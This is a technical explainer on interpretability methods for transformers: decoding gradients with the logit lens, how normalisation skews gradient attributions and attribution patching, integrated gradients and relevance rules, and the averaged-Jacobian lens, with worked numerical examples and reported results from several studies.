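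Gradients on GPT-2's residual stream always have a mean of zero. This is because every later step subtracts the mean before using the stream, so adding the same amount to all 1,024 numbers can't change the loss. Layer norm rescales a long vector to a length close to √1,024, or 32. When the input's length is about 0.1, its variance equals ε, the small constant that layer norm adds to the variance, and the output's length falls to 22.6. As the input gets shorter still, the output becomes nearly proportional to it.

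Katz and colleagues decoded the gradients of single neurons in the second MLP matrix at layer 14, with "Paris" as the target. The second column below gives the formula's results for the lengths they report.

| Length of gradient | Length after division | Top tokens | Bottom tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.212 | 31.9 | "Paris", "Marse" | "ufact", "Logged", "otomy" |
| 0.033 | 9.9 | "ufact", "Gerr", "sheriff" | "Paris", "ienne" |
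| 0.001 | 0.3 | comma, "the", "and" | "VIDIA", "advertisement", "Dialogue" |
| 0 | 0 | comma, "the", "and" | "VIDIA", "advertisement", "Companies" |

In the first two rows, "Paris" moves from one end of the list to the other because the two neurons' activations have opposite signs. Both gradients are long enough to be readable. The gradient in the third row has length 1/3 after division, so the bias determines nearly all of the ranking. Its list differs from the zero vector's only in the third token from the bottom.

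LayerNorm returns its bias for the zero vector, so the last row is GPT-2 medium's fixed ranking, with common tokens at the top and rare fragments at the bottom. If "VIDIA" appears at the bottom of a GPT-2 gradient, it is worth checking the vector's length before interpreting the token.

The same effect explains why, in Katz and colleagues' plots of the target token's rank, the curves for all positions before the final one meet at the same value at the last layer. The gradients at those positions are exactly zero in that layer, so the plots show the target's rank under the bias alone.

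Without a bias, ε makes the probabilities more even but doesn't change the ranking of tokens, even for a short gradient. Llama2-7B uses RMSNorm and has no such bias, so short vectors there don't produce a list of common words. The bias therefore can't explain why an empty token ranked below "Paris" and "BBC" in the Llama2-7B examples. A zero vector gives every token a logit of zero, so any ranking it produces comes from how the software breaks ties.

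### Lengthening gradients before decoding

Katz and colleagues address this by normalising each gradient before applying the logit lens, a method they call the Normalized Logit Lens. If this scales every vector to a length of 1, for example, the division in GPT-2 medium's layer norm then gives them all a length of about 31.8, whatever their original length.

The target for the Pikachu prompt in GPT-2 XL was "music". At the first token, "P", the ordinary lens ranks "music" lowest in 6 of the 24 layers shown. With normalisation, "music" or "Music" ranks lowest in 17. At "of", where the model makes its prediction, normalisation changes neither the top nor the bottom token in any of these layers. For the Messi prompt in GPT-2 medium, normalisation largely replaces tokens such as "VIDIA" with ones related to "Paris", most noticeably in the last layers and at "ion".

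The first few layers stay unreadable with either method, though. At "P", layers 0 to 6 have fragments such as "lean" and "ocus" at the bottom both ways, so short vectors don't explain the noise there.

Lengthening a gradient also makes a negligible one look important. A neuron whose gradient has length 0.001 changes about 1,200 times less in a training step than one whose gradient has length 1.212, but after normalisation both can produce an equally clear list of tokens. "Music" appearing at "P" in 17 layers shows the direction of the updates, but most of them have almost no effect on the model. Katz and colleagues therefore colour each heatmap cell by the gradient's original length. The colours matter with the ordinary lens too, because LayerNorm removes most differences in length between long vectors. For instance, it rescales gradients of length 0.297 and 1.212 to lengths of 30.3 and 31.9.

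### The derivative of LayerNorm

Adding LayerNorm to Katz and colleagues' theory shows what it does to a gradient on the way down. Let s be √(variance + ε) and o a vector of d ones. If g is the gradient with respect to the output of LayerNorm, the gradient with respect to its input is

δ = (1/s) · (I − o oᵀ/d − x̂ x̂ᵀ/d) · (gain × g)

The bias does not appear in LayerNorm's derivative because it is a constant. The term with o removes the gradient's mean, and the last term removes the part of the gradient along x̂. RMSNorm's derivative lacks the term with o.

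For the vector (2, 4, 4, 6), s is 1.41 and LayerNorm with a gain of 1 gives (−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41). Suppose the gradient with respect to this output is (1, 0, 0, 0), so only the first number affects the loss. The formula gives (0.18, −0.18, −0.18, 0.18) for the input, so the fourth input number affects the loss as much as the first. Raising it increases the standard deviation, which brings the negative first output closer to zero, and this outweighs the effect of the higher mean. If four tokens had unembedding vectors along the four axes, ranking them by the input gradient instead of the output gradient would move the fourth from a three-way tie for last to a tie for first.

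That is an extreme case, because the vector has only four numbers. In GPT-2 medium, the two subtractions affect only 2 of 1,024 directions, so they usually change a ranking much less. But at the final hidden state, they make the gradient almost perpendicular to the state, which causes problems for attribution methods that multiply the two.

Because of the division by s, doubling the final state halves its gradient, even though the model's prediction hardly changes. A gradient may therefore be shorter on one prompt than on another only because the hidden state was longer.

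### The gain counts twice

The backward pass through the final normalisation multiplies the gradient by the gain, and applying the logit lens to the result multiplies it by the gain again. The part of the gradient that travels straight down the residual stream keeps the first multiplication, so the logit lens also applies the gain a second time at lower layers.

In the previous section, the gradient was (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) for "Barcelona", "Madrid" and "Paris". If the unembedding vectors lie along the axes, the gain is (0.6, 1, 1), and we ignore the division and the subtractions, the backward pass changes the gradient to (0.36, 0.3, −0.9), and "Barcelona" still ranks first. The lens multiplies by the gain again, giving (0.22, 0.3, −0.9), so "Madrid" ranks first.

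Whether this is an error depends on the question. To find out which unembedding vectors the gradient was made from, a researcher should undo the gain, or decode the gradient taken after the final normalisation. But a training step adds a multiple of −δ to an MLP's output, and the model will then apply its gain to that vector on the way to the logits. Applying the gain twice is correct for predicting this direct effect. The bias doesn't belong in that calculation, because the training step doesn't change it. A suitable score is

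W_U · (gain × δ)

up to a positive factor and a usually small correction from the derivative. Without a bias, ε and the length of the gradient can't affect the ranking, so there is no need to lengthen short gradients.

### Flipping the sign

Flipping a gradient's sign exactly reverses its token list only when there is no bias. The lens adds the same bias to δ and to −δ, as in this invented example:

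| Token | Score from gradient | Score from bias | δ decoded | −δ decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | −3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| "the" | −2.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| "VIDIA" | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient gives "Paris" the strongest score, but the lowest-ranked token of δ is "VIDIA" and the highest-ranked token of −δ is "the". Reading the bottom of the δ ranking favours rare tokens, while reading the top of the −δ ranking favours common ones. The Backward Lens heatmaps use the bottom of the δ ranking, so in GPT-2 they should contain too many rare fragments.

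The neurons in the earlier table suggest that the problem is modest for longer gradients. For the neuron whose gradient has a length of 1.212, "Paris" is at the top of the list and "ufact" is at the bottom. For one whose gradient has a length of 0.033, the two are swapped. The lists aren't mirror images, but the gradients aren't exact opposites either, because each also contains contributions from other positions.

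### A gradient isn't a kind of hidden state

All these complications arise because the lens treats a gradient as if it were a hidden state. A hidden state is a quantity the model computes, while a gradient measures how much the loss changes per unit of that quantity, so the two respond differently to a change of units.

Suppose a model has no normalisation, and we double the first coordinate of every hidden state and halve every weight that reads it. The model's predictions and the logit lens output stay the same, because the halved first column of W_U cancels the doubling. The gradient with respect to that coordinate is halved, because a one-unit change now has half the effect. Decoding the gradient with the halved column of W_U then reduces the coordinate's contribution to a quarter of its original value. The gradient's token list can therefore change even though the model's behaviour has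 not. The normalisation gain also rescales each coordinate, which is why it enters a gradient's readout twice.

Rotating the coordinates changes gradients and hidden states in the same way, so comparing either with the unembedding vectors still makes sense after a rotation. Decoding gradients like hidden states also makes practical sense, because once a training step has written −δ into an MLP's weights, the MLP adds −δ to the stream, where it becomes part of a hidden state. But −δ is then a small addition to a much longer vector, and the model applies the final normalisation to the sum, never to δ alone.

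### Post-norm models

In a post-norm model, the readout also depends on every normalisation above the chosen layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* adapts the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer chess network of this kind. For the state after layer k, the method is to:

1. set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero
2. keep the later normalisations and their gains, recalculating the mean and standard deviation each time
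3. drop the biases of the later layers and normalisations
4. pass the states for all 64 squares of the board to the part of the network that chooses a move.

The gains accumulate, unlike in a pre-norm model. After the tenth layer, ten normalisations remain. If a coordinate has a gain of 0.9 in each, its weight falls to 0.35 relative to a coordinate whose gain is 1 throughout. Applying the output step directly after the tenth layer would leave out these gains and could rank the moves differently.

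The decoded moves make sense as chess. In a tournament between the layers, where each layer always played its top-ranked move, the rating rose from 351 at the input to about 1,030 in the middle of the network, 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 for the full network. But the correlation between a layer's ranking of the moves and the final ranking stays near zero through the middle layers and rises sharply only in the last ones.

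The paper's main finding is that the network often ranks the right move first in a middle layer, then ranks another move above it in later layers. Dropping the normalisation biases could have produced this result by changing which move comes first. When the researchers kept the biases, the share of puzzles solved changed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, and nearly the same puzzles showed the effect. This is good evidence for the finding, but it concerns the top move and gives little information about lower ranks. It also may not apply to language models, where the bias can favour commas and "the" over tens of thousands of other tokens.

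### Settings to report

Two researchers can decode the same vector and get different ranks, so a published readout should state:

- whether it applies the gain and the bias, and ideally the ranks with and without the bias
- whether the mean and the standard deviation come from the decoded vector or from the model's actual run
- the value of ε and the original lengths of the vectors, especially for gradients
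- whether a gradient was taken before or after the final normalisation, its sign, and which end of the list is shown
- whether the scores were divided by the lengths of the unembedding vectors
- for a post-norm model, which of the later normalisations and biases remain.

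## When do gradient attributions mislead?

Gradient attribution scores how much each part of a model contributed to an output. A gradient measures the effect of very small changes, but researchers usually want to know the effect of large ones, such as deleting a word or switching off an attention head. The scores mislead when the effect of a small change doesn't predict the effect of a large one, which happens often in transformers. Normalisation causes a separate problem by making the scores over the final hidden state add up to zero.

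### Scoring everything with one backward pass

Let f be a number computed from the model's output, such as a token's logit, and let a be an activation, such as a hidden state, a head's output or one neuron's value. If a changes by a small amount δ, f changes by about δ · ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to a. Removing the activation means changing it by −a, so

f(as it is) − f(with a set to zero) ≈ a · ∇f

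Researchers call the right-hand side gradient × activation, or gradient × input when a is a token's embedding. One backward pass computes ∇f for every activation in the model, so it can score every token, layer and component at once.

In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used this gradient estimate to shorten the reasoning that models write before an answer. It approximates how far the log-probability of the correct answer would fall if a reasoning token's hidden state were set to zero. Measuring that drop exactly takes a separate run for each token, while the estimate takes one forward and one backward pass for all of them. They combined it with an estimate of how much each token's state would help if copied into a run without any reasoning, then fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring tokens. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B lost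 2.4% of its accuracy, compared with 4.3% when an outside model chose the tokens. The scores are therefore useful for choosing tokens, though this doesn't show that they match the effect of zeroing. Even when they measured the effects of zeroing and copying exactly, the two rankings of tokens were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07), so a token's importance depends on which effect is measured.

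Zero is also an unusual replacement, since a model never produces an all-zero hidden state in normal use. Activation patching avoids this by copying in the activation a′ from a second prompt, but it needs a new run for each activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives a 70-billion-parameter model 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all of these effects from gradients:

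f(with a′) − f(with a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇f

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. With a′ = 0, it is gradient × activation with the sign reversed.

### Which number to differentiate

Suppose the target for the Messi prompt is "Barcelona". A researcher could differentiate its logit, its log-probability, or its logit minus that of a rival such as "Madrid". With x for the final state after normalisation, the gradients with respect to x are:

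| Quantity | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Logit of "Barcelona" | u_Barcelona |
| Log-probability of "Barcelona" | u_Barcelona − sum over all tokens k of p(k) · u_k |
| Logit of "Barcelona" minus logit of "Madrid" | u_Barcelona − u_Madrid |

The log-probability gradient is the one that Katz and colleagues decoded, with the opposite sign. Taking "Barcelona" out of the sum and writing p for its probability turns it into

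(1 − p) · (u_Barcelona − ū)

where ū is the average vector of the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The log-probability gradient therefore compares the target with its average competitor, then shrinks the result by 1 − p.

If "Barcelona" has a probability of 0.99 and "Madrid" has the other 0.01, the gradient of the log-probability of "Barcelona" is 0.01 · (u_Barcelona − u_Madrid), a hundredth of the gradient of the logit difference. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same factor, 1 − p, while studying how training examples influence predictions. It considers the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), as an alternative. The gradient of the log-odds is u_Barcelona − ū, where ū is the probability-weighted average over the other tokens, and it doesn't vanish as p approaches 1.

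Within one prompt, the factor 1 − p shrinks every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. But in an average over many prompts, those where the model is confident contribute almost nothing. The factor also makes the scores poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. Suppose the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.99 and another city 0.01, a lead of 4.60 logits. If a single head supplies the whole lead, removing it leaves both cities at 0.5, and the log-probability of "Barcelona" falls by 0.68 (ignoring normalisation). Gradient × activation predicts a fall of only 0.01 × 4.60 = 0.046, about fifteen times too small. When applied to the logit difference instead, it gives the correct fall of 4.60.

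Attributions for a single logit also credit components that raise every token's logit equally. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show a similar effect with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", and its high score explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When they instead took the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for "barking" and another word, "dog" counted in favour of "barking" over "crying", and "stop" counted in favour of "barking" over "walking".

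They tested this on pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores identified that word better overall than the ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random ones. The advantage was usually larger when the word was further from the prediction. However, the test assumes that the models rely on the word that grammar picks out, and a model might get "herself" right from some other cue.

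A contrast has the drawback that someone must choose the rival token. Kramár and colleagues used the log-probability, and warn that a rival may not be meaningful when several continuations are plausible. The choice is easier when a model has made a mistake. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies benchmark failures by attributing the logit of the wrong token minus that of a plausible alternative.

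Attribution scores also depend on which inputs are scored. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Attribution for "noir" goes mostly to "Le chien est", because the model's own words have become part of its input. Someone who wants to know which English word "noir" came from needs to score only the prompt, and the attribution then points to "black". Over 120 general-knowledge questions, a model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%, but that doesn't mean the question hardly mattered.

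### Why the scores over the final state cancel

RMSNorm gives the same result for h and 2h, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Any score f computed from the normalised state therefore satisfies

f(c · h) = f(h) for every c > 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

h · ∇f = 0

For the logit, the log-probability and the logit difference, the gradient is perpendicular to the hidden state, so gradient × activation summed over the whole state is zero.

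Take h = (3, 4), an unembedding vector of (1, 0) and a gain of 1. The root mean square r is 3.54, so the logit is 3 / 3.54 = 0.849. From the derivative of RMSNorm, the gradient is

(1/r) · ((1, 0) − (3/25) · (3, 4)) = (0.181, −0.136)

The two coordinates' scores are 3 × 0.181 = 0.543 and 4 × −0.136 = −0.543, which sum to zero. The second score is negative even though the unembedding vector is zero there, because raising that coordinate would increase r and so lower the logit.

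The usual remedy is to treat r as a constant during the backward pass. The gradient is then (1, 0) / 3.54 = (0.283, 0), and the total is 3 × 0.283 = 0.849, which equals the logit. With r constant, the gradient with respect to h is (gain × u_t) / r. Each component c is added into h, so the gradient with respect to c is the same. Its score is therefore c · (gain × u_t) / r, which equals its term in direct logit attribution.

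Freezing r doesn't always give a better estimate of what removal would do. Suppose that h is the sum of an embedding (1, 4) and a head's output (2, 0):

| Component | Gradient × activation | With r frozen | Fall in the logit if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 4) | −0.362 | 0.283 | −0.566 |
| Head (2, 0) | 0.362 | 0.566 | 0.506 |
| Both | 0 | 0.849 | 0.849 |

The frozen version is more accurate for the head but has the wrong sign for the embedding. Removing the embedding, which is a long vector, shrinks r and raises the logit from 0.849 to 1.414. Changing r affects only the model's confidence, not the order of the tokens, so freezing r is reasonable for finding out which token a component favours, but not how confident the component makes the model.

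Real models contain neurons that affect predictions mainly through r. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) examines three such neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium, which have large weights but affect all logits about equally. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average worsened the model's predictions, but had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm. An attribution that freezes r and differentiates a logit difference would give these neurons almost no credit.

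Baroni and colleagues also compared direct logit attribution with the effect of subtracting each head's output from the final state in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. So frozen scores can disagree with removal in a real model, as they do in the table's example with two-number vectors.

The total attribution can be nonzero at lower layers. Doubling a hidden state at layer 5 makes it larger relative to what the later layers add, which can change the prediction. If the later layers supply most of the answer, scaling up the early state reduces their relative contribution and makes the total negative. A negative total over early hidden states therefore doesn't mean that the prompt made the answer less likely.

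### Saturation and cancelling paths

The confident softmax above is an example of saturation, where a function is so flat at its current input that the gradient predicts almost no change. Attention weights also come from a softmax, so they can saturate too. With two positions, a head that scores one of them 6 points higher gives it a weight of 0.9975. If patching a query turns that lead of 6 into a deficit of 2, the weight falls to 0.12. That is a drop of 0.88, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.02.

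Kramár and colleagues found many cases like this among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, where attribution patching gave low ranks to activations with large effects. To correct this, they recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

They also describe a problem with components whose direct effect on the output is nearly cancelled by their indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. But if the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To find such components, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and average the absolute scores.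 Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect removes the cancellation, so the direct effect shows up in the score.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error itself. The next term of the Taylor expansion gives

f(a + δ) − f(a) ≈ δ · ∇f + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. One more backward pass computes the new term without writing out H. If it is large compared with the first term, the original estimate is unreliable. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect but came 27th in attribution patching, which underestimated it 4.4 times. Adding the new term moved it up to 12th.

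The correction can also increase the error. In Pythia-410M, on a task where the curve bends sharply, it raised the average error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the neuron being patched was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network's response (correlation of 0.04), so correcting only for the neuron's own nonlinearity isn't enough.

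### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. For an input x and a baseline b, the score of coordinate i is

(x_i − b_i) · (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from b to x)

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In the example with a lead of 4.60 logits, the gradient of the log-probability rises from 0.01 at the actual lead to 0.5 at a lead of zero. Its average over the path is 0.149, and 0.149 × 4.60 gives 0.68, the correct effect of removing the head.

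Software approximates the average using a limited number of steps, and the user has to choose b. A common choice for language models is a vector of zeros, which isn't the embedding of any token. This choice works especially badly with RMSNorm. Moving from zero to h = (3, 4) changes only the vector's length, so the normalised state stays the same except very close to zero, where ε matters. With ε at 0.00001, more than 99% of the logit's rise from 0 to 0.849 happens in the first 1% of the path. Ten evenly spaced steps, at 10%, 20% and so on, miss that rise and give a total below 0.0001. Embeddings in a pre-norm model have a milder version of this problem, because the layers normalise their inputs but the residual stream also carries the original vector to later layers.

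Completeness can also fail when a model sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, because the choice of MLPs can switch abruptly along the path. In OLMoE, one such model, Nguyen found that this switching left a large gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(b). Keeping the choice fixed made the gap much smaller.

Whether we differentiate a token's probability p or its log-probability can also affect how the prompt tokens are ranked. Plain gradient × input gives the same ranking for both, because the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. Integrated gradients combines gradients from points with different values of p, so it weights those points differently for the two quantities and can rank the tokens differently.

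Using an activation from another prompt as the baseline avoids the artificial zero vector. The scores then explain why the model responds differently to the two prompts, so changing the baseline prompt can change the explanation. The calculation is also slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that running ten steps for every attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

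### Changing the backward pass

A cheaper approach uses a single backward pass but changes the rules for some steps. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, trying to keep the total constant. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that ordinary gradient × input can't do this through LayerNorm. Leaving out the gain and bias, the fraction of the total that survives is

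1 − variance / (variance + ε)

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, that is about one part in 100,000. They therefore freeze the standard deviation, as in the example above. They also freeze the attention weights, so the backward pass treats each attention head as a fixed weighted average of its inputs.

One test of the scores replaced every word of a text with a placeholder, put the words back starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracked the probability of the correct label. A good ranking makes the probability rise early, which gives a larger area under the curve. On one set of film reviews, the area was 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with frozen attention, 0.907 with frozen normalisation and 0.908 with both. Freezing normalisation helped on all nine datasets, which also included images and molecules, while freezing only attention sometimes made the scores slightly worse.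 Freezing attention also prevents credit from reaching the queries, so the scores show what a head copied but not why it attended there.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rules in attribution patching. It freezes the normalisation scale but leaves attention unchanged. It also changes the rule for GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLPs, which multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1, by treating Φ(x) as a constant. At x = −0.75, GELU returns −0.17, but its slope is almost zero, so gradient × activation gives the neuron a score near zero. With Φ frozen at 0.227, the score is −0.75 × 0.227 = −0.17, which is exactly GELU's output at x minus its output at zero. If x is instead replaced with its value from another prompt, the frozen rule is only an approximation, because Φ would have a different value there.

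### How well do the estimates match real patching?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which uses prompts such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the answer is "Jessica". They used 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped, and took gradients of the logit difference between the two names. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching for four of their eight models, with ordinary gradients first and the new rules second.

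| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Ordinary gradients were usually good for attention outputs but unreliable for the rest. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, they had essentially no relation to the real effects. The new rules were much better almost everywhere, but they performed worst in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it would be risky to assume they work in models many times that size.

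A high correlation can also hide errors of scale, because doubling every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that attribution patching estimated the effects of connections between components at about twice their real size. The fit was also weak (R² = 0.27). The method still beat a slower search for the parts of a model behind a behaviour in that paper, so rough scores can be good enough for choosing candidates.

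Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching as a way to choose which components to check with real patching. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they used it to rank neurons and the parts of attention heads at every position, then patched the top candidates. It took fewer forward passes to find the activations with the largest true effects than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of activations. Their fixes for saturation and cancellation usually reduced the number of passes further. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text passages, so its success doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts. With this procedure, an overestimate wastes one run, but a component with a very low score may never get checked.

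Zhang and Wang measured the errors in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects on IOI, 7% to 44% on choosing a number that exceeds a number in the prompt, and 42% to 69% on factual recall. Part of the error may come from differentiating the log-probability, which is nonlinear even where the logits are linear. They also corrupted the factual prompts with a random token, which is probably more disruptive than swapping two names.

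Integrated gradients with ten steps lowered the error on GPT-2's IOI prompts from 18% to 3%, but on Gemma 2 2B's factual prompts only from 52% to 41%. The second result is strange because, by completeness, integrating from one activation to the other should reproduce the patching effect exactly, given enough steps. Too few steps may not be the whole explanation, since the error on Pythia-410M's IOI prompts was 17% with ten steps and 19% with about four times the compute. The estimates and the real patches may differ in some other way, so these errors may not come entirely from the linear approximation.

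### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Nanda suspected that LayerNorm was a major reason attribution patching fails on the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues could test this directly because they had removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in one LayerNorm at a time with a fixed number, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The finished models predict text almost as well as the originals. For GPT-2 XL, the loss rose from 2.374 to 2.399 on text filtered to exclude unfamiliar tokens, but without the filter, a few passages made the modified model extremely overconfident.

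Direct logit attribution became exact in these models because the fixed number makes the last step linear, but attribution patching didn't improve. Baroni and colleagues measured attribution patching's errors on the residual stream for 480 IOI prompts, using similarly fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small with and without LayerNorm. Averaged over layers, the errors were slightly larger without LayerNorm, by 0.026, which is well within the variation between layers. They conclude that the remaining nonlinearities, such as attention and GELU, probably cause the errors.

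This seems to conflict with the results of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, whose rules raised the correlation on GPT-2 small's residual stream from 0.75 to 0.97. But they changed the rules for normalisation and GELU together, so the GELU rule may account for most of the gain. The experiments also differ because freezing the scale changes only the estimate, while removing LayerNorm changes the model and therefore the true effects. Applying each rule separately to the same GPT-2 prompts would show how much of the improvement comes from normalisation.

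## Can averaged gradients give a better readout?

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a readout based on averaged gradients, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. At least in Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers find the model's intermediate concepts more often with it than with the logit lens or the tuned lens. It is worse than both at predicting the next token. The J-lens replaces all the layers above a hidden state with one matrix, which takes many backward passes to compute but no training. Other researchers have reproduced some of the results on open models, but they disagree about why the method works.

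### Averaging Jacobians

A hidden state at position t affects the final hidden states at position t and at every later one, and each of these effects has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average these Jacobians:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards

In GPT-2 medium, this would give one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix per layer. They used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, from text similar to pretraining data. To decode a hidden state, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

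z_l = W_U · norm(J_l h_l)

A single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept. Averaging over many prompts should partly cancel the particular uses.

For each prompt, the algorithm is to:

1. run the model and save the hidden states
2. set the gradient to 1 for the first number of the final hidden state, at every position, and to 0 for all the other numbers
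3. run a backward pass and average the resulting gradient vectors over positions, which gives the first row of each layer's matrix
4. repeat this for every other number in the final hidden state.

A backward pass that starts from every position at once adds up each hidden state's effects on all of them. Because of the attention mask, a hidden state receives gradients only from its own position and later ones. One pass therefore covers every pair of positions and every layer. The last step is to average the matrices over prompts.

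Each prompt takes d backward passes for a model with hidden states of d numbers. If d is 4,096, 1,000 prompts take about 4.1 million backward passes, and ten prompts take about 41,000. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports fitting a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 GPUs.

*jspace-lenses*, a set of matrices for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, uses random projections to reduce the number of backward passes. If v is a vector of random signs, one backward pass gives vᵀJ. Multiplying this on the left by v gives v vᵀJ, which equals J on average because v vᵀ averages to the identity matrix. The Llama lens uses 32 such vectors per prompt, which takes 32 backward passes instead of 4,096, and averages over 1,000 prompts to reduce the noise.

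The formula averages over later positions, whereas the algorithm sums over them. *REVEAL* (2026) describes Anthropic's published code as summing too. If every pair of positions has equal weight and all prompts have the same length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes.

Averaging separately for each t would give a different matrix. In a three-token prompt, the last position's effect on itself would have a weight of 1/3, while each of the first position's three effects would have a weight of 1/9. The last position can affect only itself, and that effect is close to the identity, so the larger weight would push the matrix towards the identity. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* leaves out the last position because it adds a near-identity term even when the effects are summed. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the published code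 also skips the first 16 positions because the hidden states there have unusual statistics.

### An activation times an averaged gradient

Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the earlier two-number example, the later layers swap the two numbers, so J is the matrix that swaps them, turning the state (1, 4) into (4, 1). The swapped state scores 9 for "Barcelona" and 7 for "Madrid", as in the model's real output. The tuned lens would have to learn this swap from data, while the J-lens gets it by differentiating the later layers.

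We can also compute the scores in the opposite order. With a gain of 1 and ignoring the division, which doesn't affect the ranking, a token's score is

u_t · (J h) = (Jᵀu_t) · h

The vector Jᵀu_t is an averaged gradient. It gives the average effect of a change in the hidden state on the token's score, over prompts and later positions. For "Barcelona" it is (1, 2), whose dot product with (1, 4) is again 9. For "Madrid" it is (3, 1), and the dot product is 7. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the version with a gain, Jᵀ(gain × u_t).

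The J-lens therefore ranks tokens by gradient × activation, using a gradient averaged over other prompts. This avoids two problems described earlier. The scores don't cancel to zero, because the gradient starts from the final state before normalisation. Changing the units of the hidden state also leaves the product the same, whereas it can change the tokens you get by decoding a gradient with W_U.

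Computing the vector for only one token takes one backward pass per prompt instead of d, if the pass starts from gain × u_t. Decoding only one hidden state doesn't require building the matrix either. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) multiplies a Jacobian by a single vector in a constant number of passes. The full matrix is worth building when there are many states to decode, because each readout then takes only one matrix product.

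Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens has no constant term. A linear approximation around the average hidden state h̄ would be

average output + J(h − h̄)

but the lens keeps only J h. So it can't fall back on the model's average prediction when the hidden state contains little information, as the tuned lens did in Sonnet 4.5's early layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out another consequence of doing without training. Because the matrix comes from the model's own derivatives, a poor readout may be informative about the model's architecture.

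### Finding intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, covering multi-step facts, associations, prompts in other languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and spelling mistakes. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a later post that uses similar sets, gives examples. After "lo opuesto de 'grande' es", the intermediate concept is "small", since the model may work in English before answering in Spanish. After "resturant", it is "restaurant". For a description of a woman who can't buy groceries without strangers whispering and holding up their phones, it is "fame".

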